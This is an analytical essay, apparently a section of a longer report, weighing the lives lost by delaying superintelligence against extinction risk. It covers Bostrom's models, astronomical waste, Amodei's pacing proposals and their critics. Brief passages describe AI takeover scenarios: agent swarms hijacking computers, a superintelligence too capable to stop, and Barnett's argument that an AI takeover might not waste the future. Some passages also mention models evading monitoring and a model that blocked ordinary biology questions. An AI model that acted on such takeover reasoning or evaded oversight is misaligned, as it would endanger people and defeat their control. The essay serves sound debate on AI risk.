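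| Case | Bostrom's constant 2.5% | Constant 0.75% | Rising from 0.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk, *g* = 10% | 8 months | 11.4 years | 7.0 years |
| 50% risk, *g* = 10% | 9.4 years | 20.1 years | 13.2 years |
| 50% risk, *g* = 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years | 5.1 years |

The correction matters most for moderate risks that fall slowly. In Bostrom's version, with a 20% risk and *g* = 10%, waiting ten years cuts life expectancy by about 9% compared with launching at once. With the rising hazard, the same wait raises it by about 5%.

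The correction matters less once the other complications are included. With 3% discounting and life twice as good after the launch, the best choice in the first case changes from launching now to waiting 2.4 years, even at a constant 0.75%. Bostrom tried a much bigger change, in which mortality fell to 1/1,400 as soon as a system was ready, and found that the best pauses became longer, but not dramatically.

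His advice to pause late also holds up fairly well. At a constant 0.75%, the fifteen-month pause is still about right for a system that starts with a 20% risk, but the pause should last several years longer for one that starts at 50%.

None of the critics discussed below raises this point, but one made the related objection that Bostrom never estimates how likely an anti-ageing breakthrough is without superintelligence, although he models safety progress in great detail. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer delay. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years. His reply to the critic gave no probability. He agreed that progress on longevity would favour waiting, but said that it had been slow so far and that expensive treatments might not reach enough people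 to change global death rates.

### Who should want an early launch

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. The old and sick may not live to see a later launch, and people whose lives are hard have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

Under the stopping rule, old and young people have very different interests. Suppose safety research removes 10% of the risk each year. An 80-year-old with a 10% chance of dying each year should accept any risk below about 48%. A 25-year-old with a 0.2% chance of dying each year should wait until the risk is close to 1%, though that limit will rise as they get older.

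Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom thinks this view, called prioritarianism, favours an earlier launch than his models indicate. By his account, although poor countries have younger populations, people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because their life expectancy is so much lower.

The argument about the poor assumes that they would get the treatments, but several readers doubted that everyone would. If only one person in ten got the 1,400-year life expectancy and the rest kept their 40 years, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the highest tolerable risk in the now-or-never test would fall from 97% to 77%. People who expected to be left out would face the danger of a launch and gain little from it.

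Concern for family can also affect when people want superintelligence launched. An old woman may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

Some people think that dying before about seventy is bad but that living much longer adds little, as if a life were a cup that can only get so full. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and concedes that it would make the best launch date significantly later. On this view, the old would have little to gain from an early launch, while the young would risk losing years that they would probably have had anyway.

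He rejects the view because he thinks people who hold it confuse age with the miseries that now come with it, such as pain, loneliness and failing health. Extra years might be worth a great deal to someone who was vigorous and still had their friends. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but weaker evidence about whether they would risk everyone's lives for another thousand years.

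### Consent and people's preferences

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom leaves out consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He doesn't ask for unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. The surgery analogy makes the omission more noticeable, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are.

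In reply to a similar complaint from a reader, Bostrom said that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that someone can still analyse the options to inform it. He also expects that the process that settles the matter in practice will not be the most legitimate one, so he thinks the useful question is how people might nudge it.

That defends the analysis but leaves open who gets to consent for eight billion patients. A vote would not fully solve the problem. If a majority chose to wait, some old and sick people who had wanted to take the chance would die. If it chose to launch, people who had refused the operation would undergo it anyway.

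Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He thinks that if most people were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would think the question was crazy rather than answer 95%, 20%, or even 1%. Someone could reply that people are confused and would accept the gamble if they thought it through, but Häggström regards that as a kind of paternalism he cannot support when the gamble might kill everyone.

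He is right that Bostrom's tables include cases where immediate launch is best at a 95% risk. But in the basic model, this happens only if safety research makes essentially no progress, so waiting would achieve nothing. The models with diminishing value also allow for some reluctance to gamble. They don't include the wish for humanity to continue or the wish to live in a familiar world, which people may hold strongly even if fulfilling them wouldn't lengthen their own lives.

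### Everyone at risk, or most people killed

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his models could also stand for the share of humanity that the launch kills. A reader pointed out that the now-or-never test therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies exactly like a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the other 3% another 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find that plan monstrous, and anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the gamble is even worse, because the plan leaves survivors who could have descendants.

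Bostrom replied that the test is meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. The lottery would also divide people into winners and victims, he said.

The reader answered that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. For example, with a starting risk of 50% and *g* = 5%, the best time to launch in the basic timing model is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. Launching then would cause about as many deaths on average as a plan that is certain to kill a third of humanity. The objection shows that little follows from a rise in average life expectancy, though it doesn't show that the arithmetic is wrong.

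Other readers argued that a failed launch could be worse than death, for instance if a few powerful people used AI to enslave everyone else. In Bostrom's model, failure has a value of zero. If failure were as bad as success is good, the highest acceptable chance of failure in the now-or-never test would fall from 97% to about 49%. But Bostrom notes that misaligned AI might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept a higher chance of misalignment than his figures suggest.

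### How people quote the paper

One reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a case for speeding up AI and leave out its assumptions. Bostrom called that plausible and said the same could happen to much of his other work. The thought of policymakers getting hold of the paper gives Häggström nightmares. He thinks the decision to consider only existing people works as a deniability clause, which lets Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion as the mere result of a calculation.

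People repeat Bostrom's short phrases more readily than his caveats. In November 2026, wolajacy's post against pausing used nearly the same line as Bostrom about everyone dying, although Bostrom's models often favour a short pause later. In the same month, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) put the 1,400 years in its headline, although in the paper that number is an assumption about mortality, not a forecast.

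Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and is therefore worth working out separately. In a 2003 paper, he took the impersonal view and found that even very long delays could be justified.

Giving future people even a little weight delays the launch considerably. One reader altered the basic model so that people would sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy for all later generations. With a starting risk of 50% and *g* = 5%, this change postpones the launch from about nine years to about 22, which halves the risk at launch to 16%.

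Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait longer still. For that person, the danger of waiting is that something else wipes out humanity first, and individual deaths in the meantime don't count. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.1% a year and safety research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, the stopping rule is to launch when the AI risk falls to about 0.9%, compared with 18.6% in Bostrom's model. A risk that started at 20% would take about 29 years to fall that far.

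## The case that a catastrophe outweighs any delay

Bostrom made his case for very long delays, which rests on the impersonal view, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003).

### Astronomical waste

Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" begins with an apparent argument for hurrying. The stars are already burning, and an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people with lives worth living. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If the inhabitants were simulated minds running on computers built around the stars, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second.

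Bostrom thinks that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because a civilisation that dies out never settles the stars. He applies this argument even to utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare and might otherwise conclude that speeding up technology matters more than almost anything else.

He doesn't set out the calculation, but it is short. Suppose that a civilisation among the stars would produce an amount of welfare *V* each year for *T* years. A delay of *D* years loses *D* × *V*. Lowering the risk by Δ*p* gains Δ*p* × *T* × *V* on average. The delay is worthwhile if

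*D* < Δ*p* × *T*

The value of each year, *V*, cancels out, so it makes no difference whether the supercluster would hold 10<sup>23</sup> people or far more. Only the length of the future matters. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million, so cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of millions of years.

The argument also works with a much shorter future. If civilisation would last only 1,000 years after the technology arrived, cutting the risk by one percentage point would still justify a ten-year delay. With a billion-year future, a one-year delay has to lower the risk by one part in a billion to be justified. This threshold is higher than the one part in a quadrillion that follows from Barnett's 10<sup>23</sup> future lives, because Bostrom also counts the future lives lost to the delay.

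Bostrom says that the conclusion holds under some discounting of future welfare, but the rate has to be very low. At 3% a year, the future is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and a one-percentage-point cut in risk justifies a delay of about four months. At 0.1% a year, the same cut justifies about ten years. An unavoidable 0.1% annual chance of extinction from other dangers would have the same effect as discounting at that rate, because humanity's future would last 1,000 years on average. The figure of 10 million years therefore assumes that a civilisation that survived its present dangers would be extremely safe afterwards.

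The meaning of "astronomical waste" has shifted since 2003, when Bostrom's subtitle referred to the loss from delay. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry written for the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), writers now typically use the phrase for the loss from never expanding into space.

### Why irreversibility matters

Another argument for waiting doesn't depend on future generations. People can end a slowdown that turns out to be a mistake and still get the benefits later, but nobody would be left to correct a launch that killed everyone. Waiting therefore has what economists call option value, because it keeps the choice open while people learn more.

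Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise prevent every death. Launching it now would kill 820 million people on average. If its developers study it for five years first, about 310 million people die in the meantime. A safe system would have saved them, and the system has a 90% chance of being safe, so the average loss is 279 million. Waiting is worthwhile if the developers have a little over a one-in-three chance of finding any danger in time to fix it.

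KatjaGrace compares people who fear a permanent pause to someone who is on fire but doesn't want anyone to put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She thinks such people trust present-day society much more than later societies, and will sacrifice a great deal to make the decision now. Her point about who gets to choose is a good one, because a disastrous launch would take the choice away from later generations, who could still restart development after a pause unless laws or lost investment made that too difficult.

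She also thinks that badly designed regulation will very often just slow AI down by accident, so its stakes are as small as those of over-regulation. That is plausible for a rule that adds paperwork, but less so for one that moves development to a less careful company or country, which could make a catastrophe more likely.

Her claim that the stakes of over-regulation are minuscule depends on the probability that a delay would prevent a catastrophe. At *a* = 1, a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by just one in 10,000 would cause about 75 times as many deaths among existing people as it prevented.

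### If the risk is close to certain

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will almost certainly die. Developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so they cannot choose exactly which goals a system ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to pursue goals its makers never intended, to use resources that people need to live, and to be too capable for anyone to stop.

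If they are right, delay loses far fewer lives. The break-even formula assumes that AI would deliver its cures, but a system with a 95% chance of killing everyone has only a 5% chance of delivering them. At *a* = 1, each year of delay then loses about 3 million lives on average instead of 62 million, and the break-even risk reduction falls from 0.76 percentage points to about 0.04.

At that level of risk, delay can be worthwhile even if it makes AI no safer. Bostrom assumes in his timing paper that people would live another 1,400 years after a successful launch. With today's death rate of about 0.75% and a 5% chance of success, a year of waiting costs the average person about half a year of expected life (0.75% × 5% × 1,400). But it also gives them a year they probably wouldn't have had otherwise. On these assumptions, waiting is better whenever the risk is above about 90%.

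This argument could persuade someone who cared only about their own survival, but it depends almost entirely on the probability of extinction. Anyone who shares Barnett's estimate of about 4% has little reason to accept the argument. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face support the claim that developers can't fully control what their systems do. Near-certain extinction is a much stronger claim, because every safeguard and every attempt at correction would also have to fail.

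Yudkowsky and Soares make their claim about present methods, so it supports a ban that lasts until researchers understand AI far better. If they are right, a two-year pause followed by a launch with the same methods would do little more than give everyone two more years of life.

### A researcher at risk of cancer

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, could benefit greatly if AI cured cancer soon, but she would still prefer a delay. She writes in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026) that she carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier, when she was 35. Carriers have a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by age 40, and her mother developed the disease at 45. Amodei, who was once her mentor, predicted in 2024 that superhuman AI could cut cancer deaths by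 95%. Pierson still hoped that GPT-6, OpenAI's next major model, would disappoint.

One of her reasons is that she doesn't expect a quick cure. A computer can generate endless chess data by playing against itself, but data about cancer come from biological experiments and clinical trials, and doctors cannot experiment freely on patients. She also thinks medicine hasn't taken full advantage of the AI it already has. In a survey she advised on, most AI experts expected slower progress than the heads of the leading companies do.

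Her other reason is that more powerful AI would affect much more than cancer. She writes that she would cheer for such AI if a cure were its only result. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she would wait longer for medical gains if the delay gave society more time to deal with the effects on jobs, inequality, surveillance and warfare.

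The title makes her sacrifice sound larger than it is. She gives up little by waiting if AI is unlikely to cure cancer soon, but she would give up much more if Amodei were right. The apparent conflict between her preference and Bostrom's claim that people in poor health should want an earlier launch mostly reflects a different forecast of what AI could do for her.

Pierson uses the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model to show how unprepared institutions are. Anthropic feared people might use the model to develop bioweapons, so it blocked answers to most basic biology questions, which made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. A couple of days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely. The episode supports her complaint about haste, but it also shows how quickly caution can hinder medical research.

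The obvious response is Andreessen's remark that any slowdown will cause deaths. Pierson can accept a later cure for herself, but a slowdown would make every other carrier of her mutation wait too, including those who would rather take the risk. Going fast also imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them, many of whom will never need a cancer cure. Her essay shows that a well-informed patient can prefer delay, but it is little evidence of what most patients want.

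### Whether AI successors would preserve the future

Barnett accepts that an asteroid that destroyed all complex life would waste the whole future. He thinks an AI takeover would not, because the AIs could go on to build an interstellar civilisation. If their experiences or preferences mattered morally, he argues, an impartial utilitarian would have no reason to prefer humans to them. He compares a takeover to the ordinary way each generation dies and the next takes its place.

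He still thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time. But if the future isn't lost, only the risks to those people are left to weigh. He thinks those risks favour speed unless people are unusually cautious or believe extinction is very likely (above 50%, for instance).

One critic objected that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. Another thought AIs would probably not care about the things people care about. Barnett replied that an AI civilisation could also be better than ours, and that people should suspend judgment until they have stronger evidence. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in these arguments to see how arbitrary the preference for humans looks.

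The impersonal formula can include this disagreement. Let *s* be the value of an AI-run future as a share of the value of a human one. A takeover wastes only the remaining share, so a delay is worthwhile if

*D* < Δ*p* × (1 − *s*) × *T*

With a billion-year future and a one-percentage-point cut in risk, the longest acceptable delay falls from 10 million years to one million if the AIs' future would be worth 90% as much as humanity's (*s* = 0.9). The limit stays above ten years until *s* reaches 0.999999. Barnett's argument therefore requires the AIs' future to be worth, on average, at least as much as humanity's, or very nearly as much. If it would be worth more, then on the impersonal view a takeover would be an improvement and preventing one would be a mistake.

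Small doubts about the successors' moral value therefore matter a lot. If there is a one-in-ten chance that they would have none, and they would otherwise be worth as much as people, *s* is 0.9. Barnett expects economic pressure to give AIs complex preferences, and adds that if they had none, the usual reasons for fearing a takeover would be weaker. But an AI could pursue goals without feeling anything, so his answer is most convincing to people who, like him, think preferences matter in themselves.

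The first critic simply preferred human civilisation to an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Barnett doubts that most people care much about the human species itself. He imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone now alive gets a hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens settle the world. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the first.

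They probably would, but the example shows only that people care more about their own lives than about the species. In a fairer test, everyone would get the same hundred years in both futures, and people would choose whether humans or aliens should come next.

Barnett's reply seriously challenges the astronomical waste argument when the danger is an AI takeover. It doesn't apply to an engineered pandemic that leaves no capable AI behind. It also doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument works even if only people alive today count.

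### Tiny probabilities and distant predictions

Bostrom says that even the slightest effect on the probability of eventually settling the stars outweighs any effect on when it happens. Taken literally, this is hard to accept. Suppose that a year's delay lowered the risk of extinction by two parts in a billion. That would save about 16 people now alive on average, while up to 62 million would die during the delay. Under the impersonal argument, the delay would still be justified if the future lasted a billion years.

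Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it lets a tiny probability of an enormous gain decide what to do. Nobody can measure a change in risk of two parts in a billion, or even tell whether a delay would raise or lower the risk, since a war, for example, might break out in the meantime. These are good objections to accepting a delay for any reduction in risk, however small. They are much weaker against someone who expects a slowdown to lower the risk by a percentage point, because a 1,000-year future would then be enough to justify waiting ten years.

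Barnett makes a related objection in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*. He argues that people struggle to predict what a policy will do over twenty or thirty years, so claims about its effects over billions of years are not credible. He would therefore judge AI policy by its short-term effects, like any other policy.

Extinction is an unusual case because people can be confident that an extinct species will stay extinct. It is much harder to know whether a slowdown would prevent extinction, but that is a question about the coming decades. Barnett's objection is stronger for an AI takeover, since nobody can predict what AI successors would do over a billion years. The same scepticism should apply to predictions that people now alive could live for 1,400 years.

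### How long people alive today could wait

People who hold the person-affecting view reject the premise that failing to create future people is a loss. Bostrom considered this view in 2003 and reasoned that, if nobody then alive would live to see the stars settled, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the world's six billion people. He thought this loss was comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it was very important but did not outweigh everything else.

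He also argued that it would be overconfident to put the chance of some people living that long below 1%. Those people would need humanity to survive and the technology to arrive before they died. A delay of ten million years would not help them, so the astronomical waste argument does not work for someone who holds this view.

The argument from irreversibility still has some force, because extinction would be irreversible for people now alive too. But deaths during a pause are also irreversible. If the annual death rate starts at 0.75% and rises as people age, about 4% of people now alive would die during a five-year delay, 24% during a twenty-year delay and 98% during a hundred-year delay.

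The next table shows how long a delay could last before fewer of today's people would live to benefit than with an immediate launch. Both underlying assumptions are generous: that waiting removes the entire risk, and that a successful launch would prevent every later death.

| Chance that an immediate launch kills everyone | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | just over 1 year |
| 5% | 5.5 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
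| 20% | 17 years |
| 50% | 36 years |
| 90% | 74 years |

The limits would be longer if AI prevented only some deaths, or if the calculation counted the years people enjoy while they wait. They would be shorter if waiting removed only part of the risk, as any real slowdown probably would. Even with a 50% risk, the limit is less than the 40 years the average person has left.

On the person-affecting view, irreversibility is a good reason for a delay only if the delay is short compared with a lifetime. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 10%, a two-year pause has to lower it to about 8.5% to break even, and a nine-year pause has to lower it to about 1%.

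## The case for slowing only the most advanced models

Dario Amodei hopes that slowing frontier models would gain a year or two, a short time compared with a lifetime. Meanwhile people would keep the AI they already have, and researchers would have time to make the next models safer.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei accepts that slowing AI would delay its benefits. He expects it to bring cures for most major diseases, much faster economic growth and a revival of democracy. He himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

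When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models then could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was, he writes, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. Bostrom favours a late pause for a similar reason.

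The attack on Hugging Face and recursive self-improvement persuaded Amodei that investing in safety was no longer enough. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, and he says it has sped up progress drastically since about the summer of 2026. He worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

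That damage alone would not justify much delay. At $10 million per life, $300 billion equals 30,000 deaths, about as many as occur worldwide in four hours. The case for waiting a year depends on his further claim that the possible damage would keep growing as AI became more powerful.

Amodei believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce" the risk, but he gives no figure. At *a* = 1, a two-year delay has to lower the risk of extinction by 1.5 percentage points. According to the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 (*AI三大死敌罕见联手*, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes mass extinction this decade above 10%. Researchers would have to remove about a seventh of the risk if it is 10%, and more than a third if it is 4%, as Barnett thinks.

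In his November essay, Amodei says careful developers and governments can make the risks of AI very small. He rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this view more than he argues for it.

### From three steps to five rules

The September essay proposed three steps. Companies would first admit outside evaluators, with roughly the access that employees have, to check their safety work. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In November Amodei proposed five principles for a law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026),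 in *AI*, describe:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine frontier models, and the government can block both their release and their internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. Companies wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
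5. Developers may not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The waiting period is the most selective of these rules. It restricts a new model's use in AI research but not in medicine, so a cancer laboratory could use the model immediately if the developer released it. The rule would affect the laboratory only by delaying the next model.

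Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, which exempts safety and security research. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" in such a close race. But Anthropic's caution also keeps finished models from people who could benefit now. According to Parekh, the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

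Amodei still rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, thinks the benefits are too great to give up, and believes developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed this could be done safely.

### Agreement without a speed limit

The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote only "Dario is right", according to *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026). Neither endorsement specified what pace would be too fast.

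Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a partial answer on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

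*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, since a requirement to prove safety could stop a developer, but the proposal restricts nobody until someone chooses the first limit.

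OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which its chief scientist proposed in Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It measures how well a model predicts text. If *q* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, then

perplexity = e<sup>*L*</sup>, where *L* is the average of −ln *q*

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Developers measure the loss, *L*, after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text.

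Anthropic's chief science officer responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but objected that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code through trial and reward. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on how low a model's loss could go would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

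Kaplan's other two objections are about incentives, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A cap would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. He would add measures of the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

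In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress a cap would still allow. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the capability of the best models. If this also held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Someone who wants to keep most of AI's benefits might welcome that, but the remaining progress would come from the kind of training Kaplan considers riskier.

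### Protective technologies first

Selective slowing applies the broader idea of differential technological development, Bostrom's 2002 term for speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing those that endanger them. Suppose AI able to design a pandemic pathogen would arrive in five years, and vaccines that can be developed fast enough to stop it would arrive in seven years. People would be exposed for two years. Delaying both by a year would leave that gap unchanged, but delaying the AI by a year and bringing the vaccines forward by a year would close it.

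Anthropic follows this logic with its waiting period, using a new model for safety research first. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff into alignment, security and safeguards, and has used its models to help find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its systems.

The approach is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because a model that can design a vaccine may also be able to design a pathogen. Blocking dangerous biology can also block cancer research, as it did with Fable 5. If defenders depend on the newest models, slowing those models also holds back defence. That is acceptable if attackers have to wait too, but it makes things worse if attackers can get equally good models elsewhere.

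In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Venkatesh Rao (2026) makes this case to people who want AI to advance quickly, with the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." A rushed project can finish later than a careful one if it breaks down. Suppose racing ahead has a 10% chance of causing an accident that leads governments to ban frontier training for ten years. If pacing halves that chance, it saves six months of expected delay, so a slowdown of less than six months would bring the benefits sooner on average. The argument holds even for someone who gives no weight to the accident's victims. It fails if the powers that governments gain for pacing make a long ban more likely, as Barnett might expect.

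### Whether the delay is long enough

The AI Futures Project supports much of Amodei's proposed law but thinks it would gain far too little time. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping on safety research. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary.

The group also modelled how long Amodei's measures would delay powerful AI. The last column below applies the break-even formula to its estimates.

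| Measure | Median delay to powerful AI | Break-even at *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.22 to 0.32 points |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 4 weeks | 0.06 points |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days | about 0.005 points |

In the estimates for waiting periods, "powerful AI" means AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. These estimates assume that companies apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. In the estimate for the training delay, the term means AI with dangerous capabilities. Postponing one training run gains so little time because the company's other research continues. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain and thinks the last one is slightly too low.

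People who fear under-provision have less reason than Lifland to worry about these short delays. Even if AI would prevent every death, the longest delay in the table needs to lower the risk by only about a third of a percentage point to be justified.

Lifland also doubts the fifth principle, which makes progress depend on evidence of safety. He prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Regulators can measure computing power, whereas judging whether a model is safe enough leads to disputes that nobody can yet settle scientifically.

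### Who sets the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but objects to letting a company that is winning the race write the race's rules. Karpf says all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants to make compulsory for its rivals.

Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei bases the idea on bank supervisors, who have power because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the Anthropic employee at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

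Amodei's November proposals address part of this. He now says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, and he wants the government to be able to block models. He adds that obeying the new law should not shield companies from liability for harm, and Mowshowitz quotes that passage with approval. But a legal mandate wouldn't by itself stop evaluators from hoping for jobs at the companies they inspect.

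Whether pacing would entrench the leading companies depends on its form. A cap on capability holds them back while others catch up. Compulsory tests and evaluators add costs that a rich company can bear more easily than a newcomer, although Amodei would apply them only at or near the frontier. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's second essay. Investors evidently didn't expect the plan to ruin the company, but one day's trading isn't enough to show that they expected it to hurt competitors.

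Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Such agreements make customers wait longer and pay more, whatever the companies' motives. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A law that binds every company avoids much of the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement. Pachocki's plan may also reduce it, because each company would adopt the limits individually.

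### Giving ground to China

Earlier in 2026 Amodei thought that substantially slowing AI was untenable, because authoritarian states would carry on if democracies stopped. He now hopes to gain a year or two for safety work, but he says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, they could take the lead before that work was finished, and if they were less careful, the slowdown would raise the risk.

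His solution, Stanton reports, is to slow China too, by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping Chinese firms from using data centres remotely, protecting models from theft and cracking down on distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs). Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power, partly because of export controls.

These controls also do harm, because a chip shortage holds back ordinary uses of AI too. A count of forgone welfare has to include patients in China, which has about a sixth of the world's people. An international agreement that limited only frontier training would harm them less, but each government would have to verify what the other was doing.

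### Existing models or the next ones

Slowing only the most advanced models sacrifices less welfare if existing models can provide most of AI's benefits. Suppose that AI in full use would prevent half of all deaths, and that the slowdown delays later models by two years. To justify the delay, the slowdown would have to lower the risk of extinction by only 0.08 percentage points if wider use of existing models could achieve nine-tenths of that benefit, but by 0.68 points if it could achieve only a tenth.

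If Pierson is right that medicine has not caught up with the AI it already has, pacing would do patients little harm, and even the AI Futures Project's pause would do them fairly little. Barnett expects the largest gains to come from AI that can replace human labour, so in his view delaying the frontier would delay most of AI's benefits. Amodei's position is harder to defend if the cures he forecasts depend on the models he wants to slow.

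## What economic models say about trading growth against risk

Slowing AI would delay higher incomes as well as cures. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk the extra income is worth.

### When to switch AI off

Jones imagines that people can run a powerful AI for *T* years and then switch it off. While it runs, consumption (what people spend on goods and services) grows at a rate *g*, and each year there is a chance *d* that the AI kills everyone. If consumption starts at *c*<sub>0</sub>, then after *T* years

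chance of survival = e<sup>−*dT*</sup> and *c* = *c*<sub>0</sub> e<sup>*gT*</sup>

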